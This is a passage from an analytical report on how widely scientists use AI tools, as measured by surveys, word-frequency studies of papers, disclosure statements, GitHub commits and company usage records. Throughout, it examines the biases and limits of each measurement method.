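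Surveys by companies with services to sell can be even less accurate. Enago, which sells editing and publishing help to authors, surveyed 457 researchers, editors, reviewers and policymakers. Its *97% Have Embraced AI. 99% Question It* reports that 97 per cent use AI in their research workflow. If the true figure were 85 per cent, as in the Russian survey, AI users would have to be nearly six times as likely as non-users to reply. That is quite possible if most people on a company's mailing list buy help with their papers. Research Solutions, which sells software for finding and managing papers, reported that 58 per cent of more than 400 professionals use AI at least daily, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The survey's sample included people at drug companies and consultancies.

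Self-selection can also make AI use look less common than it is. Nature posted its poll on its website, on social media and in its newsletter, so anyone who felt strongly about AI could answer. Of the respondents, 48 per cent felt negative about AI, and 63 per cent said that the risks of using it to analyse data and literature outweigh the benefits. If opponents were more likely to reply than contented users, the poll's figure of 34 per cent who never use AI would be too high. The results don't show which group was more likely to reply.

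A large sample does not correct for differences between the people who reply to a survey and those who don't. With 10,480 responses, chance alone would move a result by only about one percentage point, but the bias would remain. Alvero and colleagues, who took more care than most, drew a random sample of people who had published in 50 sociology journals over five years, added everyone who had written a computational article, and weighted the 433 responses to correct for sex, location and the extra computational authors. Even so, only 11 per cent of the general sample and 24 per cent of the computational authors replied. Of the non-computational sociologists who replied, 25 per cent use generative AI weekly. If none of the 89 per cent who did not reply use it weekly, the true share would be 3 per cent, and if all of them do, it would be 92 per cent. Neither extreme is plausible, but the responses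 alone cannot rule them out.

### Differences between disciplines

Oxford University Press asked, "How often do you use AI tools in your academic research?" and 2,201 researchers answered. Those in the social sciences and in science, technology and medicine gave nearly the same answers. Researchers in the arts and humanities were half as likely to use AI frequently and about twice as likely never to use it (35 per cent). The table also gives results from narrower fields, including one row from *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026), which surveyed software engineering researchers. Figures are comparable only where the measure is the same.

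| Field | Measure | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and medicine | Use AI tools frequently | 35% | Oxford University Press, reported by Research Agenda |
| Social sciences | Use AI tools frequently | 36% | Oxford University Press, reported by Research Agenda |
| Arts and humanities | Use AI tools frequently | 18% | Oxford University Press, reported by Research Agenda |
| Software engineering | Use generative AI for research | 74% | *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* |
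| Sociology, computational | Use generative AI weekly | 28% | Alvero and colleagues |
| Sociology, other | Use generative AI weekly | 25% | Alvero and colleagues |
| Economics | Use coding agents more than once a week | 39% | Anthropic |
| Political science | Use coding agents more than once a week | 25% | Anthropic |
| Public health | Use coding agents more than once a week | 6% | Anthropic |
| Communication | Use coding agents more than once a week | 6% | Anthropic |
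| Education | Use coding agents more than once a week | 4% | Anthropic |

The social sciences look uniform in Oxford's figures, but in Anthropic's, economists are about ten times as likely as education researchers to use a coding agent. Fields that use more AI overall also use more agents, but the differences between fields are larger for agents. Part of the reason is probably that economists spend much of their time writing code to analyse data sets. Even in economics, which had the highest figure in the survey, about six in ten researchers did not use agents regularly, even though the sample consisted of quantitative researchers who had volunteered for a study of AI and were familiar with the kind of work covered by the reproduction tests described earlier.

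Mathematicians also lagged in using AI, although its results are most secure in mathematics. In Wiley's 2025 survey, physical scientists and early-career researchers used AI most, while researchers in the humanities, mathematics and statistics trailed, according to *AI is saving time and money in research*, Briefly's digest of Nature's report on the survey. In a 2025 Springer Nature survey, described in Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl's *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (2026), 69 per cent of about 1,000 researchers used AI frequently or occasionally, and mathematicians were the most likely to have no plans to use it. Both surveys came before AI models proved famous conjectures in 2026, so mathematicians may well answer differently now.

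Researchers' opinions of a new tool are a weak guide to whether they use it. In Wiley's 2024 survey, 44 per cent of computer scientists and 38 per cent of medical researchers wanted to be early adopters of AI, compared with 27 per cent of life scientists. But life scientists were as likely as other researchers to have already used AI to conduct or write up their research, according to Research Information's *AI "will play significant role in research process within two years"*.

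The German survey also divided researchers by the kind of work they do. Chugunova said in the Horizons interview *It’s difficult for AI to achieve a high degree of precision* that her team had sorted them into line managers, analysts and "doers", whose work is manual and technical. The doers were the most sceptical, which did not surprise her, since AI offers them little. Two biologists in the same department, one working at a bench and the other at a screen, could therefore differ more in their scepticism than an average biologist and an average economist.

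### Career stage, sex and institution

Younger researchers use AI more in nearly every survey. Springer Nature found that about 48 per cent of researchers with less than three years' experience frequently used AI for gathering information and editing, compared with about 34 per cent of those with 20 years or more. The relative difference is larger for coding agents. In Anthropic's survey, just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used them every week, more than twice the rate among tenured professors.

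Anthropic attributes this to junior researchers being more comfortable with technology, working more directly with code and data, and feeling more pressure to publish. In many groups a doctoral student runs the analysis and a professor decides what to do with it, so a professor who has never used a coding agent may publish results that one produced. The share of projects that involve an agent could therefore be higher than the share of people who use one. This division of labour also means that the people who choose the questions and read the drafts often have the least direct experience of what the models can do.

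Respondents with typically male names used coding agents at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names. Anthropic inferred sex from names, which misclassifies some people, but such errors usually make a difference look smaller than it is. The difference remained when Anthropic compared men and women in the same discipline and career stage. Other surveys also found higher use among men. In software engineering research, 80 per cent of men used generative AI for research, compared with 74 per cent of all respondents. In Elsevier's 2024 survey, which included clinicians, 35 per cent of men and 27 per cent of women had used AI for work.

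The German researchers traced most of the gender gap in their data to familiarity. Women knew the tools less well, but once they had started using them, they found them as helpful as men did and, according to Chugunova, used them just as often. Neither ability nor a more negative view of AI explained the difference. Her data could not show why fewer women got to know the tools. Anthropic's results fit this explanation less well, because the gap in coding-agent use was slightly wider among people who had already tried AI for research than in the whole sample. This could be because familiarity with one kind of tool does not carry over to the next. Someone comfortable with a chatbot may never have worked in a command line, so each new tool may open the gap again.

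In Anthropic's survey, respondents at the 25 universities ranked highest by the Nature Index were 40 per cent more likely than others to use coding agents, and those at private universities also used them more. Money may be part of the reason, since few researchers have an institution that pays for their main tool. In Wiley's 2025 survey, 58 per cent of corporate researchers said that their organisation provides AI tools, against 40 per cent across all sectors. About 70 per cent of Wiley's respondents used a freely accessible tool, including some of the 48 per cent who also had access to a paid one.

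Elsevier found that a third of corporate researchers had not used AI at work, according to World Pharma Today's *New data from Elsevier finds one in three corporate researchers have not*. That implies about 67 per cent had, compared with 58 per cent of researchers overall. But only 122 corporate researchers took part, so the margin of error is about eight points either way and the difference could be mostly due to chance.

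### The output of coding-agent users

Anthropic asked its respondents how much they had produced in the previous six months, and compared agent users with other researchers in the same discipline and career stage who answered in the same week. On average, agent users had started about 0.25 more projects (around 10 per cent more) and posted about 0.5 more working papers (around 75 per cent more), which implies that the other researchers averaged about 2.5 projects and two thirds of a working paper. Agent users had also sent out more grant proposals, and possibly more conference submissions, but they had not submitted more papers to journals or resubmitted papers any faster.

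Anthropic does not claim that the agents caused any of this, and notes that early adopters may have been more productive all along. Its randomised experiment is meant to test whether the agents have an effect. Anthropic suggests that the journal papers may be missing because coding agents are too new for projects begun with them to have reached a journal, or because the agents help people start projects more than perfect them.

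The dates make that last possibility look likely. Much of the enthusiasm for Claude Code among researchers began in late December 2025, but the six months covered by Anthropic's survey started in August or September 2025. A social scientist who started using an agent at New Year would have had it for about two months before the survey, and most working papers take far longer than that to write. Yet the largest difference was in working papers already posted. People who were about to publish a lot anyway may have been the quickest to try a new tool, and they had the most code to write.

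## Traces of AI use in papers and code

Papers and code can show traces of AI use even by researchers who never answer surveys. Word frequencies suggest that by December 2025 AI models had helped to write or edit some part of nearly nine in ten biomedical papers, though very few papers disclose it. Traces of AI in the research itself are rarer. About 1.5 per cent of scientific publications in 2024 applied a large pretrained model as a method, and about 2 per cent of scientists with public code were using Claude Code in February 2026. Scientists surely use chatbots to polish prose more often than they give models research to do, but polishing is also easier to detect, so these figures exaggerate the difference.

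### Words that became common after 2022

Readers often fail to recognise AI text. In a 2023 study, they missed about a third of AI-written medical abstracts, according to United Nations University's *Adoption and Detection Overview*. Counting words across many papers works better, because language models overuse certain words, such as "delves", "potential" and even "these". In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during the Covid pandemic with the number predicted from earlier years. They applied it to the vocabulary of over 15 million biomedical abstracts and found 379 style words that had become markedly more common by 2024.

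Two members of that team and a new colleague have since used the word list to estimate AI use in nearly 1.2 million papers from PubMed Central, an open archive of biomedical research (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*). For example, they fitted a straight line to the monthly share of abstracts containing "these" from 2018 to 2022. Extending the line to December 2025 gives 33 per cent, but the actual share was 50 per cent. If the line correctly shows what the share would have been without AI, AI editing explains the extra 17 percentage points.

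The true share of AI-edited abstracts must be higher than 17 per cent, because some of them would have contained "these" anyway and others still don't. Let β be the share of papers that authors edited with AI. Let h be the share of human-written papers that contain the word, and m the share of AI-edited papers that contain it. The observed share q is then a mixture:

q = (1 − β)h + βm, so β = (q − h) / (m − h)

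Nobody can observe m, but it cannot be more than 1, which gives a minimum:

β ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h)

For "these", the minimum is 0.17/0.67, or 25 per cent. Holzwarth and her colleagues then replaced the single word with a set of marker words and counted the papers that contained at least one. An AI-edited paper almost certainly contains a word from a large set, so m is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. If the set is too large, nearly every human-written paper contains one of its words too, and random noise makes the estimate unreliable. They tried sets of different sizes, discarded the noisy ones and kept the highest remaining estimate. For abstracts in December 2025 it was 68 per cent, and for whole papers 89 per cent.

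The estimate depends on the papers that contain none of the words. With one set of 251 words, 17 per cent of papers contained none in 2022 and only 5 per cent in 2025. If AI editing explains the fall, about 70 per cent of the authors who would otherwise have written a paper without any of these words used it, or 68 per cent after allowing for the trend before ChatGPT.

### Two other ways to count words

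An older method needs samples of AI text. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took papers from before ChatGPT and had a language model produce comparable text. They counted how often each word appeared in each collection, then estimated the share of AI text in a given month's papers by finding the blend of the two that best matched them. When they tested the method on blends they had made themselves, its estimates were within 3.5 percentage points of the true share.

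One study estimated how much of the text in 1.12 million papers and preprints had been written or edited with AI. By September 2024 the estimate was 22.5 per cent for computer science abstracts, 7.7 per cent for mathematics and 8.9 per cent for Nature and its sister journals. In November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the estimates were already 2.4 to 3.4 per cent, so a result that low isn't evidence of AI use. The method's results also depend heavily on which model produces the sample text and with what prompt. Holzwarth and her colleagues note that two teams applied the method to the same computer science abstracts from early 2024, and one got 18 per cent while the other got 35.

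In a paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2026), Kyle Siler of the University of Toronto studied 7.3 million articles from four publishers, Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS. He measured how often marker words occur per thousand words in each article, and how far the distribution of these rates had shifted since 2022. He estimated that the share of articles showing AI use rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 36 per cent in 2024 and 57 per cent in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues think these estimates are too low, because the method assumes that human and AI writing never have the same rate of marker words, and so misses AI-edited articles whose rates could also occur in human writing.

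### Why the estimates range from 12 to 77 per cent

The table compares estimates for 2024 and 2025. They disagree mostly because they count different things.

| Source | Text examined | What counts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | Papers with AI editing (minimum) | 14% | |
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts | Sentences that a model substantially changed | 22.5% (September) | |
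| Siler | Whole articles, four publishers | Articles with unusually many marker words | 36% | 57% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | Papers with AI editing | 31% | 53% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Whole biomedical papers | Papers with AI editing anywhere | 52% | 77% |
| Nanyang Technological University | Biomedical articles | Articles with a passage classed as AI-written | | 12.4% |

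The lowest figure for 2025 comes from Richard She, whose work is described in *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (Nanyang Technological University, 2026). He ran thousands of biomedical articles through Pangram, a commercial detector that judges one passage at a time, and it classed at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4 per cent of the articles from 2025. An author who asks a chatbot to fix the grammar in her own paragraph would probably raise the word counts without triggering the detector. If both figures are right, most AI-assisted papers in 2025 were written by a person and corrected by a model.

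The estimates also depend heavily on length, because a longer text has more places where AI editing could appear. A typical abstract has about 250 words and a typical full paper about 5,200. When Holzwarth and her colleagues tested a random 255-word passage from each paper, their estimate for December 2025 was 40 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for full papers. The estimate was 68 per cent for passages from discussion sections and 32 per cent for passages from methods sections. So "nine in ten papers" means that nine in ten had some AI editing, perhaps in only one paragraph.

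All these estimates also need a figure for what people would have written if language models had never existed. That figure "stopped being observable in November 2022", according to an astronomy preprint quoted in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* by the journal editor who blogs as telescoper (2026). A straight line projected past that date becomes less reliable the further it runs. If scientists had picked up some of the vocabulary just by reading AI-edited papers, so that 12 per cent of purely human papers would have been word-free in 2025 instead of about 16, the estimate of 68 per cent would fall to 58. Holzwarth and her colleagues tested their procedure on simulated papers, and its error was always under two points. But they gave it the correct human word frequencies, so the simulation checked the arithmetic without testing the straight-line projection.

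*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), which applies excess-word counts to Korean, reports that none of its checks can distinguish text written by a model from text by a person who has learned to write like one. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *The extent to which artificial intelligence is used in biomedical research articles* (2025), words such as "advancement" began to decline in late 2024, possibly because authors had started telling chatbots to avoid them. Nobody knows whether this effect is larger than that of people learning to write like models.

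The country estimates suggest another error, which Holzwarth and her colleagues do not discuss. Their method in effect measures AI use among authors who would otherwise have written word-free papers, and assumes that everyone else uses AI just as much. In 2022, 21 per cent of papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers were word-free, compared with 8 per cent from English-speaking countries. Authors in the first group also use AI more (an estimated 72 per cent, against 37 per cent), so the method overrepresents heavy users. Averaging the two groups by their number of papers gives about 61 per cent, seven points below the estimate for all papers, though papers with no recorded country may account for part of the difference. For the same reason, the 89 per cent is probably a little high.

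Even so, it seems right that a large majority of papers show traces of AI use. In Wiley's summer 2025 survey, over 70 per cent of respondents said they used AI for help with writing, and people may well use it more than they admit. Kobak at first suspected a mistake in the calculation, according to *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026), a report in China Science Daily.

Word counts can't show how deeply scientists use AI, however. Andrew Gray of University College London notes in the same report that text a model wrote from scratch and text it only tidied have similar features. The national figures also fit differences in language better than differences in research methods. The 2025 estimate is 85 per cent for South Korea, 82 for China, 39 for the United States and 28 for Britain.

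### Why mathematics scores low

Mathematics has the lowest share of AI text in nearly every count. Liang and his colleagues estimated the share in mathematics introductions at 4.1 per cent in September 2024, barely above the error they found in papers from before ChatGPT. More recently unslop (2026), which makes an AI-text detector, scored 12,750 papers from the preprint site arXiv and flagged about a third of the new ones. NeuronFeed, a news site, reports that the detector flagged 65 per cent of papers in computer science, 56 per cent in quantitative biology and 0.7 per cent in mathematics. Each field's figure is based on about 300 papers, so the detector flagged roughly two mathematics papers. Unslop had set it to flag 0.4 per cent of papers from before ChatGPT, which is about one paper in a sample of that size.

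Some of this gap was real, since mathematicians also lagged in the 2025 surveys. But a page of mathematics also has fewer ordinary words, and the sentences between the equations use conventional phrases ("let", "suppose that", "it follows that") that leave little room for the adjectives typical of AI writing. NeuronFeed acknowledges that the detector may have trouble with equation-heavy text.

Mathematicians' own statements show that the detector misses most AI use. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, Epoch AI) reports that the share of mathematics preprints on arXiv that acknowledge AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. Even the April figure is several times what the detector found over the twelve months to July. In August, 6 per cent of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. A word count can't detect AI use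 when a mathematician gets the key step of a proof from a model and writes it up herself, though this is a much deeper use than having a model write the text.

### What authors acknowledge

Acknowledgements would be the best trace of AI use if authors always disclosed it, since they know what they did. Epoch AI tracks acknowledgements in physics, biology, statistics and mathematics, and for mathematics it has AI models read the full text of every preprint that mentions AI. Its biology figure, the 17 per cent mentioned earlier, comes from Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*. That figure is for biology preprints in 2026, while the word counts put AI editing at 77 per cent in biomedical papers in 2025. These are different populations, but if biologists behave alike in both, only about one in five of those who use a model mention it.

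The undercount in journals is much larger. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), from Peking University, found that one in 40 papers suspected of AI writing disclosed it. Of the 5,114 leading journals it examined, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, 2 allowed it without conditions and 1,529 had no policy that He and Bu could find. Among 75,172 full papers published since 2023, 76 disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025.

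He and Bu's ratio of 40 to 1 implies an AI text share of about 17 per cent in that quarter (0.43 × 40). That is lower than the later estimates, and with a share like Holzwarth's the ratio would be well over 100 to 1. But He and Bu may have missed some disclosures, because they counted statements in the methods and acknowledgements. Many journals want these statements in a separate section before the references, and a few ask for them only in the cover letter or submission form, which readers don't see.

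A journal's AI policy seems to make little difference. AI text grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. Two thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with a policy, which is roughly what chance would produce, since about 70 per cent of the journals had one. He and Bu acknowledge that the comparison is weakened because they did not know when each journal adopted its policy. Some policies may have been only weeks old, too recent to affect papers that take months to appear.

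Authors report disclosing AI use more often than this. *Researchers 'not fully disclosing' AI use, OUP survey reveals* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly half of journal authors did not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use. Slightly more than half therefore said they did, or had nothing to acknowledge, which is hard to reconcile with 0.43 per cent or even 17. Some of the difference must come from disclosures that only editors see, and some from authors who don't think polishing counts. People may also be reluctant to tell a publisher that they broke its rules. He and Bu suggest that authors keep quiet partly because they fear reviewers will doubt the originality of the work. The lack of an acknowledgement is therefore no evidence that a paper was written without AI, and an acknowledgement may be incomplete. An editor at the Open Journal of Astrophysics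 who blogs as telescoper says that in his experience authors who declare AI use understate it.

Economists also rarely disclose AI use in their papers. For *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) had Claude read the acknowledgements of all 11,718 working papers issued from 2018 to October 2026 by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American outlet for new economics research. ChatGPT then repeated the study independently. The share of papers acknowledging AI use rose from zero to about one in twenty. By contrast, 39 per cent of economists in Anthropic's survey were using a coding agent every week by early 2026. Working papers appear long after the analysis, and the survey attracted enthusiasts, but these two factors alone are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

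As a less direct sign of AI use, Wallsten also checked how often papers thank human research assistants, who do much of the data cleaning and coding that an agent can now do. The share fell from 40 per cent before ChatGPT to 37 per cent afterwards, and the decline was not concentrated in the papers that disclose AI use. The exception was the NBER's small series on statistical methods, where 8 of 28 papers in 2026 disclosed using AI, mostly for drafting and coding, and only 2 thanked an assistant. Wallsten noticed this series only after looking through all of them, and with 28 papers the result could be due to chance.

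Rising disclosure of AI use can mean more use or more candour. The sixfold rise in mathematics between April and August probably reflects both, since models became much better at proofs in 2026 and mathematicians were pressing one another to be open about using AI. For example, Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University opened every new arXiv paper in two branches of mathematics during one week in September to see which had an AI statement. He explains in *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) that he also intended to write politely to authors about their duty to report their methods.

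More disclosure would still not show how much AI contributed to a paper. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) complains that journals ask authors to disclose that they used AI but not which choices it shaped. He proposes that researchers keep a short record as they work, so that others can check the decisions a model influenced. Without something like this, an acknowledgement of ChatGPT could mean that it corrected a comma or that it supplied the idea behind the paper.

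### Models that papers name as methods

Some scientists use a model as a research tool, to classify images or label thousands of documents, and cite it in their papers. Trišović and colleagues at MIT traced these uses for 1,629 foundation models, large pretrained models that scientists can adapt to many tasks. The October 2026 version of their study covers 522,248 papers that cite at least one of these models. They extracted every sentence that cites a model, along with the sentences around it. They then used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort the citations by whether an author mentions the model as background, uses it as it is, or customises it by training it further on the author's own data. They count the last two as adoption.

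The sorting model labelled 4.6 per cent of pure background sentences as use or customisation. One such label is enough to count a paper as an adopter, so a paper that cites models ten times, always as background, has a 38 per cent chance of being wrongly counted (1 − 0.954^10). Trišović and her colleagues checked samples by hand and corrected for this. They calculate that, without the correction, relying on language models' labels would overstate adoption by 22 per cent and customisation by 124 per cent.

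The estimated share of publications that adopted pretrained models rose from 0.06 per cent in 2016 to 1.5 per cent in 2024, when it reached 38 per cent in linguistics, 19 per cent in computer science and 4.3 per cent in engineering. The overall share is far below the 52 per cent of biomedical papers with AI-edited text in the same year. Some of that difference is real, since few studies in 2024 needed a pretrained model to get their result, but the method relies on citations and misses a lot of use. A biologist who has ChatGPT write her analysis code rarely cites the paper that introduced GPT-4, and she isn't counted if she doesn't. The method also misses anyone who cites a model once in the introduction and uses it later without citing it again. The figures therefore cover the use of models as research instruments well, but include very little of their use as assistants.

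The study's best-known result is that the average model scientists adopted in 2015 had 5.4 times as many parameters (adjustable values) as the average model developers built that year. By 2024 the average new model had 6.9 times as many as the average adopted one. These figures are from the October 2026 version. The first version had a different size comparison, so older accounts give other ratios. Nearly three quarters of the models adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, while nearly three quarters of the models built that year had more. Across all of science up to 2024, the team found fewer than 10,000 adoptions of models with over 100 billion parameters, the class that includes GPT-4.

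Trišović and her colleagues read this as science falling behind. That is fair for reading and writing, where larger models are plainly better. It is less clear for image models, which still make up nearly half of the uses. A laboratory whose small network counts cells well enough has no reason to switch to a model a thousand times the size, just as some of David's farmers were right not to buy a reaper. A few very large models can also skew an average, and developers built several of them. The age of the models is stronger evidence of a lag. Physicists were using models that were six years old on average, and even linguists and chemists were more than three years behind. Microsoft helped to fund the study, and OpenAI gave research credits. The data end in 2024, before coding agents were useful to most scientists.

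### Claude Code on GitHub

Claude Code by default lists itself as a co-author of the commits, or saved changes, it helps make, so anyone can search for it in public code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* (2026), Charles Yang of Renaissance Philanthropy used this to count scientists who use the tool. He started from some 14 million profiles on ORCID, a register that gives each researcher a permanent number, and kept the 15,933 people who had linked an active GitHub account and recently published a peer-reviewed paper. By February 2026, 331 of them, or 2.1 per cent, had made a commit with Claude Code.

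Use differed less between fields than it does in surveys. It was highest among economists and social scientists, at up to 3.4 per cent, and lowest among mathematicians and environmental scientists, at about 1.4 per cent. Early-career and senior scientists used Claude Code more than those who had first published three to ten years earlier. Yang suspects that people waiting for tenure take fewer risks. Anthropic's survey, in contrast, found that use fell with seniority, though professors who share their code publicly are not typical. Most institutions had no public users.

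Yang extended the growth he saw and forecast about 10 per cent by the end of 2026. That implies a doubling time of

10 months × ln 2 / ln(10/2.1) ≈ 4.4 months

Fitting a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent to the same two points gives a speed b of almost 2 a year, about twice that of hybrid corn in Iowa. The forecast extrapolates from a short, unusual period that includes the surge of interest around New Year and a further jump in late January, when the new semester began, so it can easily overshoot. He wants more scientists to use these tools and recommends hackathons to encourage them, but that doesn't affect the count.

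The 2.1 per cent figure probably overstates somewhat the use of Claude Code in science as a whole, because scientists who link a GitHub account to their research profile write more code than most. Among scientists who write code, it must be an underestimate, possibly a large one. It leaves out commits to private projects, and many researchers keep their code private until the paper is out, or permanently if the data are confidential. Users can also switch off the co-author line, and others run an agent on files they never put on GitHub.

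Anthropic's survey of quantitative social scientists, which began in the same month, gives an idea of how much the count misses. Its figures imply that about 17 per cent of the sample used Claude Code regularly, while Yang's highest figure for a comparable group is 3.4 per cent. For selection bias alone to explain the difference, Claude Code users would need to have been about six times as likely as everyone else to answer Anthropic's email. The offer of free access to Claude could have made them somewhat more likely to answer, but six times is a lot, and it seems more likely that most of these researchers were working in places that GitHub's public search doesn't cover.

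## What company usage records show scientists asking AI to do

Company usage records include AI use that scientists don't mention in their papers or show in public code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a study of such records in the autumn of 2026. In all three, scientists mostly ask for work on text, data and code. Anthropic also scored how well AI could do each research task and compared the scores with use, which is the most direct measurement so far of the gap between capability and use. It found that scientists use Claude most for the tasks AI does best, but its method can't measure how much of that capability they leave unused.

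### Research sessions with Claude

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026, with 128,914 in Claude's general-purpose products (Chat and Cowork) and 78,135 in Claude Code. All came from personal plans, so scientists whose university buys Claude for them are missing. This may exclude few people, since only 11 per cent of Springer Nature's respondents said their institution pays for their main AI tool. Anthropic also left out Claude Code sessions that a program ran without a person involved. This probably removed some of the most ambitious use, such as agents that researchers have built into an automatic pipeline.

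Anthropic did not know which of its users were scientists, so it had a language model read each transcript and decide whether the session was research. The model then assigned each research session to a field, a subfield and a task. Sessions by a professor, a student writing a thesis and a chemist at a drug company could all count as research. Anthropic's researchers kept only the labels, not the hypotheses or data in the conversations, according to 박's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a detailed Korean summary. They published a figure only if enough different accounts contributed to it.

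The labels come from SciNet, a catalogue that divides science into 34 fields, 318 subfields and 7,262 tasks. Lukas Althoff, one of the report's lead authors, built it with Cristian Alamos. They had a language model describe research the way the US Labor Department's O*NET database describes jobs, and checked the result against thousands of papers and laboratory protocols. Anthropic's comparisons depend on SciNet's estimates of how many hours a year researchers spend on each task.

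Anthropic tested its classifier on 5,000 invented transcripts with known labels. It got the field right 83 per cent of the time, the subfield 74 per cent and the task 69 per cent. Half of the transcripts still contained wording from their labels, and on the other half, task accuracy fell to 64 per cent. When Anthropic kept only the roughly 60 per cent of sessions classified with the most confidence, the report's correlations changed by no more than 0.04. This is reassuring about broad categories, but real sessions are probably messier than invented ones, since a scientist may go from a plot to an email to a grant budget in one sitting.

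Computer science had the largest share of Claude sessions (11.9 per cent), followed by engineering (8.4) and medicine (7.7). The imbalance was much greater in Claude Code. Computer scientists make up 4.3 per cent of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7 per cent of Claude Code research sessions. Researchers in AI and machine learning, a subfield of computer science, make up 1.2 per cent of researchers but accounted for 15.2 per cent of those sessions, nearly 13 times their share. Anthropic assigned fields by research topic, so a biologist's programming counts as biology, not computer science.

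Chemists and medical researchers used Claude less than expected for their numbers. Social scientists used it more, but those other than economists made little use of Claude Code. This matches Anthropic's earlier survey, in which economists were the heaviest users of coding agents.

The table compares sessions with the time that, by SciNet's estimates, researchers spend on four of Anthropic's eight categories of research work.

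| Kind of work | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Drafting a manuscript was the most common single task in both products, accounting for 18.6 per cent of Claude sessions and 11.1 per cent of Claude Code sessions. This is surprising because only a third of the social scientists who used AI in the earlier survey had ever drafted prose with it. Habits may have changed in six months, and the samples differ. The classifier may also have counted requests for help with one awkward paragraph as drafting, because SciNet's list doesn't record how much of a task researchers delegate.

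According to SciNet, researchers spend 63.4 per cent of their time on teaching, peer review and other non-research work, and Anthropic excluded that time. This leaves under 15 hours of a 40-hour week for research, of which data analysis would take about four and coming up with ideas about one.

### What scientists rate as important

Anthropic also surveyed 528 researchers, who ranked generating ideas and hypotheses as the most important activity for research results, followed by gathering data. Scientists use Claude for both less than the time they spend on them would suggest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) lists the reasons Anthropic offers: gathering data often takes physical work, ideas may come up in sessions that the classifier labelled as something else, and some scientists prefer to think of their own ideas or doubt the quality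 of AI's.

This mismatch is easy to overstate. A small share of sessions for ideas is partly to be expected, because choosing a question matters a great deal but takes little time. Data gathering's share of Claude use is 0.4 times its share of research time, a larger shortfall than for ideas (0.6 times). The survey and the sessions also cover different people. Most survey respondents were active AI users in the life and health sciences, where collecting data can take months of lab work, while computer scientists dominate Claude Code.

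According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), 38 per cent of respondents think AI already matches the best researchers at analysing data, and 94 per cent expect it to by 2030. Forty per cent think AI will be able to complete a whole project alone by 2030, and 64 per cent by 2035.

### Comparing use with capability

No benchmark covers 7,262 research tasks, so Anthropic had a language model judge them. The method resembles the Elo ratings used in chess. The judge sees two research steps at a time and picks the one that AI could do more easily. The winner gains points and the loser drops some. In chess, the ratings R of two players give the score that player A can expect against player B:

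E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score 76 per cent. Beating a much stronger opponent earns more points than beating a weak one, so after enough games the ratings form a stable ranking. Anthropic's equivalent ranks tasks by what the company calls theoretical AI capability.

For each group of tasks, Anthropic divided its share of sessions by its share of research time. A ratio of 1 means that people use Claude for the work in proportion to the hours it takes. The fifth of tasks with the highest capability scores, which includes plotting data and running statistical tests, had a ratio of about 2 on Claude and 4 on Claude Code. People hardly used either product for the lowest-scoring fifth, which includes purifying mixtures in a laboratory and most other physical tasks. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes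 use as following capability, not the importance that researchers attach to a task.

Scores were highest, with a correlation of 0.78, for tasks that suit reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model attempt something many times and reward success. They also tended to be high for purely mental tasks (0.69) and low for hands-on tasks (−0.57). This fits the tests described earlier, in which models did best at work that a program or an instrument can check. But a language model also built SciNet, including its estimates of how well each task suits reinforcement learning, so part of the 0.78 correlation may come from similarities between language models' ratings.

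Classification errors could make the ratios of 2 and 4 too high or too low. Random errors would blur the differences between tasks, so the true ratios would be further apart. If the classifier tended to label unclear sessions as familiar tasks such as statistical testing, it would have exaggerated the differences.

The larger difficulty is that the comparison uses relative measures of both usage and capability. If every scientist doubled the number of sessions she held on each kind of task, the ratios would stay the same, although scientists would be using far more of what the models can do. The capability scores form a ranking, which would have had a top fifth even in 2020, when no model could do much research. To turn the ranking into an amount of work, Anthropic asked the surveyed researchers how much of various tasks AI could take over and attached their answers to the scores. Its scenarios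 of faster research start from these estimates, so they rest largely on the opinions of people who already use AI.

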